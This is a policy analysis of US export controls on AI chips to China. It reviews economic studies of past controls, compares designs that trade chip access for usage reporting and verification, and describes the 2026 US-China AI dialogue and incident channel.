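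The import result is striking because the rule covered only military uses. Liu and colleagues explain that American exporters struggled to tell which Chinese companies had military ties, so many avoided any deal that might get them into trouble. A rule that restricts only certain uses can therefore act much like a blanket control if sellers fear making a mistake.

The study also found that Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their patent applications in the relevant technologies by 361% compared with suppliers of the dropped goods. The starting rate was low, so this increase was only from roughly one application per company every 50 years to one every 11.

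The supplier data are also a problem. The researchers had tax records of who supplied whom only from 2014, so they applied the 2014 relationships to earlier years. A company that won customers by innovating after 2007 would therefore count as having supplied them all along.

The main results are better supported but still uncertain. When the researchers matched affected companies more closely with similar ones, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which used a smaller sample, gave similar but less certain estimates. The percentages may also depend on how the study treats the many companies with no patents or imports in a given year.

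Although the companies did more research, their sales still fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. The study doesn't show whether the new patents led to products as good as the American ones.

Other research finds that trade restrictions can encourage innovation. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that French companies adopted mechanised cotton spinning when the Napoleonic Wars cut off British trade. They also cite a study finding that China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas led companies elsewhere to innovate and develop new supplies.

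### What happens to companies on the Entity List

Cao and colleagues found the opposite effect on patents among companies on the Entity List. They identified 182 of these companies in a database of about 28,000 Chinese companies that patented regularly. For their main comparison, they matched each company added to the list from 2013 to 2019 with companies in the same sector that were not on the list and had a similar patent record.

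After listing, companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when frequently cited patents were given more weight. The fall came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such links filed more patents overall after listing. Companies with the largest stocks of patents were also less affected, which suggests that the controls did least to slow the most experienced companies.

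The effects spread to companies that weren't sanctioned. Patent applications fell in fields that used the sanctioned companies' technologies, but rose modestly in fields that supplied knowledge to them. This is consistent with the substitution model, in which a company that loses foreign inputs is worse off, but local companies that might replace those inputs gain customers.

The largest estimates of damage come from *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) of the American research organisation MITRE. It compares the financial records of 149 listed companies with those of similar unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on solvency, so on average the listed companies didn't appear closer to bankruptcy.

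Albertson and colleagues had enough data on only about one in eight of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list. They required three years of records after listing, which excluded many companies that closed or stopped reporting. They also couldn't see whether a listed company had moved its business to a new affiliate, in which case the fall in revenue would partly reflect a change of name. The average listed company in the sample had revenue of about ¥700 million a year, or roughly $100 million, so the results are weak evidence about a company as large as Huawei.

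Several other studies they review found more research and patenting after listing. These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A company can lose sales while spending a larger share of its income on research, and it can gain more patents and still depend on foreign technology. In a 2026 conference paper, Xiong and Chen argue that patenting by Chinese high-tech companies surged under the controls but brought limited economic returns and limited technical autonomy.

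### Who loses the sales and who gains them

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed staff report first issued in 2024 and revised in February 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst linked 92 targeted Chinese entities to their suppliers (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). They compared American suppliers affected by the controls with others of similar size in the same industry, from three years before to three years after a customer was listed.

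The affected suppliers also did less business with Chinese customers that BIS hadn't targeted. They ended 50% to 75% more of those relationships than the comparison group and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that other customers might pass on the goods or be listed later. This resembles exporters' reaction to the 2007 rule and suggests that even controls aimed at particular companies can give unlisted Chinese buyers a reason to look for local suppliers.

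The American suppliers didn't replace the lost customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% more than expected from overall market movements, an estimated loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total.

Some critics of the controls worry that such losses will weaken American research. An article in Lawfare argues that companies invest less in research when their market is smaller. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the affected suppliers' capital spending, but this is only partly reassuring because capital spending covers buildings and equipment rather than research.

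The targeted Chinese companies adjusted faster. Their total number of suppliers barely changed, because new Chinese suppliers replaced American ones. Revenue also rose at non-American companies that already supplied them. But the study counts suppliers without measuring the quality of what they sold, so a supplier of inferior chips counts as much as the American company it replaced. The data also come largely from public disclosures, and Chinese companies may have hidden some American suppliers after the listings.

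The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a reply titled *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* It accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales, but argues that the policy should be judged by whether those companies keep their lead over foreign competitors, which requires blocking non-American suppliers too. This is a fair objection to judging the policy by share prices. If the argument is right, the policy's success depends on cooperation from allies, which the satellite controls lacked.

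### How far this evidence applies to AI chips

The controls on AI chips differ from most of these cases because they also restrict the tools that Chinese companies need to make replacements. In the model, these restrictions slow the growth of local output while the AI boom increases demand, and both make a long delay more likely. Findings about patents from 2007 to 2013 can't show whether Chinese factories will overcome the lack of a lithography machine.

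Controls on chipmaking equipment don't work well if other countries keep selling it. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied monthly semiconductor trade after unilateral US measures against China. They report that American chip exports fell while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Chinese companies may have used some of this equipment to expand and kept some in reserve, so part of the effect of the equipment controls could be delayed by years.

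None of these studies estimates how the controls changed China's total computing power or its output of AI chips. They mostly cover small and medium-sized companies, older goods or individual listings. The October 2022 controls are harder to study because they affected all Chinese buyers of the fastest chips at once, leaving no similar Chinese group for comparison. The AI boom began at almost the same time, which also rules out a simple before-and-after comparison.

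The studies don't compare blanket with use-based controls either. Liu and colleagues studied a use-based rule on its own. Crosignani and colleagues included companies from the Military End-User List but combined them with companies from other lists. Albertson and colleagues left out the military end-use tools, which they thought were too narrow or covered too few companies to give useful estimates. A proper comparison would need similar goods under each kind of control in the same years, and Chinese buyers with the same access to other suppliers.

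The 2007 rule, however, suggests that use-based duties may not remove the incentive to replace American technology. It greatly reduced American companies' sales to China, and Chinese companies responded by doing more research. BIS had tried to protect civilian trade by letting trusted Chinese buyers apply for approval in advance, but Liu and colleagues note that most Chinese companies couldn't meet the requirements. A lighter policy can keep civilian buyers on American chips only if ordinary companies can qualify for it.

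## Designs that join controls to reporting

Several designs would give foreign buyers more American computing power in exchange for checks on how they use it. The designs differ mainly in who holds the chips afterwards, which matters because the holder can hide what the chips compute or switch them off.

### Higher limits for safer chips

Under a conditional export control, a chip with approved security features faces looser limits than the same chip without them. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (rebuilding.tech), by Tao Burga of IFP, applies this idea to the small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule. The exception's yearly limit was about 1,700 H100s per company, which Burga valued at $42.5 million. He expected smugglers to exploit it through shell companies. He would cut the limit to about 200 H100s in countries on suspected smuggling routes, but keep the old limit for chips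 that BIS had certified as "High Security".

To get the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that BIS could regularly verify that the chip hadn't moved to a forbidden country, or that the chip would become much less useful for forbidden work. For example, its operating licence could expire, or its links to other chips could slow down. Tampering would also have to be costly or leave evidence. The chipmaker would pay for the testing and report any tampering it learned of. If the protection failed, BIS could revoke the certificate for every chip of that model.

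The design is cautious because it only tightens the rules for uncertified chips. If a security feature fails, buyers get no more chips than the old exception allowed. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted properly encrypted data from some export rules and cloud companies began advertising services that met the standard.

If a buyer in Malaysia defeats the location check, however, revoking the certificate hurts the chipmaker and its honest customers, while the buyer keeps the chips it already has. The certificate also wouldn't require anyone to report training runs, although Burga lists usage metering among the features that could qualify.

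With the Diffusion Rule gone, Burga's amendment would have to be added to another rule. The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would be a natural choice, since the first four are also on his list of risky destinations.

### Chips that prove the size of a run

The signed records CNAS proposes would come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip whose output the owner can't fake without breaking its security. Besides the size of a run, the records might show which dataset it used. CNAS would start with software updates that tie exported chips to the terms of their licences. Later chips would show evidence of tampering, so occasional inspections would be enough. Eventually, chips would resist tampering well enough to make most inspections unnecessary.

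A signed record covers only the chip that signed it. If a developer trains a model on 8,000 chips but submits records from only 6,000, every record can be genuine while the reported total is a quarter too low. CNAS therefore also calls for a way to track who owns the chips.

Burga and CNAS disagree about sales to China. CNAS would reward chipmakers with easier sales to lower-risk Chinese customers, but Burga would not send even certified chips there, because a government with physical access to them might defeat the protection. Which approach is better depends partly on what happens if the hardware fails. Burga's plan would leave the controls no looser than before, whereas under CNAS's plan China could end up with extra chips and the United States with reports it couldn't trust. CNAS would have outside experts attack the features before relying on them in such a hostile setting, but chips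 sold during that testing wouldn't have the features.

### Renting with reports

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim would rather China rent chips than buy them, and think that sales reduce America's lead for little benefit. A rental provider keeps the chips, has billing records of their use and can end the service at once. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and several colleagues suggest that cloud companies keep records for regulators, check customers' claims and sometimes enforce the rules themselves.

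The licences required by the remote-access rule could carry a reporting duty. For example, BIS could approve a chip delivery on condition that the provider reports any run above 10²⁵ FLOP and each Chinese customer's total chip-hours every quarter. At 40% utilisation, a customer with 3,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the provider would have time to notice an undeclared run.

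Cutting off a customer stops its next run but doesn't bring back a model it has already downloaded. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A contract could keep the finished model on the provider's servers until an auditor checks the report, but customers would dislike the delay and might fear that someone would copy the model. The provider also has a commercial reason to overlook small problems with a large customer.

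### Assurance arrangements in the Gulf

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser, has gone furthest in accepting conditions in exchange for American technology. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding but unpublished assurance agreement. The companies drew it up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, among other protections. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties for violations and enforce them through arbitration in London.

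In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. It required both companies to meet security and reporting requirements but did not publish the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the reports cover training runs. At 30% of peak speed, 35,000 of these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks.

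G42 had good reason to accept, because the Emirates have no domestic substitute for Nvidia's chips and a company that breaks its promises risks losing access to the next generation. American companies also help to run the data centres, so Washington doesn't depend entirely on G42's word. The G42 model would be much harder to apply in China, where buyers have a growing domestic alternative and a government that doesn't want them to depend on American suppliers.

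The future of these arrangements is uncertain even in the Gulf. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports President Trump saying that American companies won't be allowed to build data centres abroad. If his administration did this, it would undercut the American-run sites that make the arrangement easier to trust.

The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the buyer gets | What it requires | What happens on a breach |
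|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional export controls | More chips without a licence | Chips with certified security features | BIS revokes the certificate, and later sales face the lower limit |
| On-chip records | Easier licensing | Signed records of computation, and perhaps an expiring operating licence | The chip stops working, if the security holds |
| Rental with reports | Use of chips without owning them | Disclosure of the customer's identity and large runs | The provider ends access, but the customer keeps downloaded models |
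| Gulf assurance | A large licensed supply and American partners | Site security, reports and limits on Chinese involvement | The company faces penalties under its contract and may lose future licences |

### One order through a combined system

A combined system could use parts of several designs. In this example, a cloud company in Hangzhou wants 8,000 H200s for a data centre in Guizhou, and hopes to buy another 8,000 a year later.

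The buyer applies through the exporter and meets the conditions of the January 2026 rule. Under the new system, it also has to forecast its large runs. It declares that it will train one general language model above 10²⁵ FLOP in the next six months and use the remaining chip-hours for experiments and customer services. BIS approves the order.

After the chips arrive, an inspector compares a random sample of serial numbers with the order. A signal-delay check would help less here than in Malaysia, because it couldn't distinguish the licensed building from a nearby military base.

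Training the language model is expected to take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run on the 8,000 chips passes the threshold after about 37 days and finishes after 44. The company sends BIS the expected total, the dates and the method of calculation, much as the EU already requires, and states that it has no military customer for the model.

At the end of the six months, the auditor compares the company's account with the chips' records:

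| Activity | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared language model | 8.4 million |
| Customer services | 12.0 million |
| Experiments and fine-tuning | 3.6 million |
| Total declared | 24.0 million |
| Busy time in the chips' records | 31.0 million |
| Unexplained | 7.0 million |

The unexplained chip-hours would be enough for another run of about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. They could also have gone to failed experiments, badly recorded customer work or inefficient computation. The auditor asks the developer for an explanation and its training records, then compares these with fingerprints of model weights that the chips had stored. If the fingerprints match a failed version of the declared model, the case ends. If they come from a model the developer never mentioned, BIS suspends the licence, refuses the second order and considers adding the developer to the Entity List.

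Refusing the company new chips would not stop the first 8,000 from running in Guizhou. Shutting those down would require an operating licence that expires. If the company had rented the same chips in Malaysia, the provider could have cut off its access that afternoon.

The legal and technical position of each step is:

| Step | Law in early December 2026 | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, customer checks and ban on military use | In force | None needed |
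| Forecast of large runs | BIS could add it as a licence condition; a general duty needs a new rule | None needed |
| Inspection after delivery | BIS can require access, but an inspection in China needs Beijing's cooperation | Available |
| Report above 10²⁵ FLOP | Needs a new condition or rule | Available, with some error in the estimates |
| Check against the chips' records | Needs a new condition or rule | Unproven if the owner wants to cheat |
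| Matching fingerprints to training runs | Needs a new condition or rule | Unproven at this scale |
| Suspension, refusal and listing | In force | None needed |
| Switching off installed chips | Needs a new rule | Unproven against a well-funded attacker |

BIS could therefore introduce licences with reporting duties fairly soon, but the reports would initially rest on records that the buyer controls.

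### Why a buyer would accept monitoring

A Chinese company has little reason to accept monitoring unless it expects access to be worth more than its secrecy and to last. Ignoring interest, it should accept if:

(V − S) ÷ (1 − p) > K

V is the yearly value of American chips over the best alternative, S is the yearly cost of monitoring and lost secrecy, and K is the one-off cost of building data centres and software around them. The chance that access continues from one year to the next is p, so it lasts 1 ÷ (1 − p) years on average. With invented numbers and a K of 15, the calculation gives:

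| Situation | V | S | p | Expected benefit | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable access, limited checks | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 60 | Yes |
| Frequent policy reversals | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 12 | No |
| Very intrusive checks | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 10 | No |
| Better domestic chips | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 10 | No |

Recent policy looks most like the row with frequent reversals, because the United States banned the H20 and then allowed it again. KJZZ reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips but would also be comfortable selling it none. His promises may also be less reliable after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver on them.

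BIS could make access more predictable by issuing multi-year licences and stating in advance what would end them. It couldn't rule out a new law or a change of president, but it could promise that a company following the rules wouldn't lose its chips because of a trade dispute. That would mean giving up some bargaining power, which this administration might not want to do.

How much confidential information a company gives up depends on what the reports contain and who reads them. Total training compute, rounded to the nearest power of ten, reveals much less than training code or customer names. But a Chinese company may be unable to report even that, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS might count as a law-enforcement body because it investigates violations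 as well as issuing licences, so a cautious company would probably ask its government first.

The Chinese government therefore has to accept the bargain too. An internet company mostly wants fast chips, but officials also have to consider whether an American agency should know what Chinese laboratories are training, and whether foreign chips will reduce Huawei's sales. They objected to the H20 partly over alleged tracking features, so they might more readily accept a licence that relied on the provider's billing records than one that relied on the hardware.

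### Leverage once Chinese chips are good enough

All these designs lose leverage as Chinese chips improve. The United States can attach conditions to H200 sales, but it can't make a Hangzhou laboratory report a training run on Huawei's chips. Trump acknowledged on 20 November that if America won't sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves".

China's domestic chips matter here even if they don't match Nvidia's. If a Chinese laboratory got 1% of the output that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 and ran the chips at 30% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks. Training on Huawei's chips is harder in practice, as DeepSeek found with R2, but a laboratory willing to accept delays could already train secretly on domestic chips while reporting the work it does on licensed ones.

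Some leverage would last longer. American companies would still have the newest chips, and China would still want better memory and chipmaking tools. Large rentals could remain attractive to companies with customers outside China. But each offer is riskier than the last. For example, relaxing controls on tools in exchange for reports would help China build its own chips, which would make future reports harder to obtain.

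The US government can obtain reports most easily while Chinese companies badly need American chips, but that is also when it sees the least reason to offer chips in exchange. If it waits until the companies no longer need American chips, it will have to offer something else, such as information about American training runs.

### Notifying each other of large runs

Under mutual notification, the United States and China would tell each other when their developers began very large training runs. An agreement could start by requiring each side to share the developer's name, the approximate compute and the expected dates. CNAS proposes using on-chip records to support international reporting agreements, though it suggests working first with allies such as Britain and the EU.

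Notice of training runs has a military precedent. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. China also warned the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. These notices reduce the risk that one side mistakes a test for an attack. Notice of a training run would be less urgent, since a run takes weeks and threatens nobody by itself. But officials could use it to learn whom to call if a model escaped its developer's control, and it could make them less likely to assume that a rival's secret project was further ahead than it was.

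An obvious objection is that a notice would help spies by telling a rival which laboratory was about to produce a model worth stealing. To reduce this risk, the two sides could leave out the location and give only a range for the compute. They could also delay the details. For instance, each developer could send a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its full record of the run, and keep the record secret. If a dispute arose a year later, the developer could disclose the record, and the other side could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed it. But the code wouldn't prove that the original record was true, and the existence of the run would no longer be secret.

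Secret military facilities are a harder problem. Neither country is likely to announce a classified run, and either could move a civilian project to a classified site to avoid announcing it. Scher and Thiergart discuss ways to verify agreements, including looking for undeclared data centres, but a military model can be small enough to train in a building that nobody would notice. Mutual notification therefore couldn't assure either government that it knew about all of the other's projects. It could still give reliable information about large commercial laboratories, whose runs are harder to hide.

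The exchange would also be unequal. American companies train the largest models and often keep their methods secret, while several Chinese developers publish their models and the figures needed to estimate compute. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, American companies would report training runs like Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the xAI model. None of the leading Chinese models with published figures would meet that threshold, though one or two might meet a threshold of 10²⁵.

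A lower threshold would make the exchange more balanced but force American companies to disclose more runs. Instead, each country could report its five largest runs of the past six months. The United States would still reveal more about the frontier, but it would learn about Chinese models before their release. Whether that is a fair trade depends on how much China already knows about American runs from spying and the press.

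### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun talking about AI, but their official accounts mention no agreement on computing power. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

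China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but outside these consultations.

The talks produced a written result during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House described the dialogue and channel similarly, calling the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence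 dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet didn't define an incident.

With a reporting threshold, governments would learn of a training run before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, while an incident channel would inform them after something has gone wrong. Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A government could report either problem without disclosing how much compute anyone had used.

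Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions, chips or computing power. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details.

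Bessent went further that day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that President Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

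Bessent's version would cover many more decisions than the 2024 statement, but he didn't say what counts as a major operation or how involved a human must be. An officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds might count as involved. Neither side could use training reports to check whether the other was keeping the promise, because the same training run could produce both a model that advises a commander and one that replaces him.

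The US and Chinese governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. Guo told CNA that the prospects for AI safety talks had probably narrowed since the scandal over allegedly diverted Nvidia chips, because Chinese officials no longer knew whom in Washington they could talk to. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, says that talks must not "drift toward global governance".

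Both sides might accept a bilateral exchange of notices, since it wouldn't need an international regulator. They could send the notices through the new incident channel once they agreed on a threshold. To trade chips for reports, however, they would also have to negotiate over export controls, which Greer said in September were not part of the talks.
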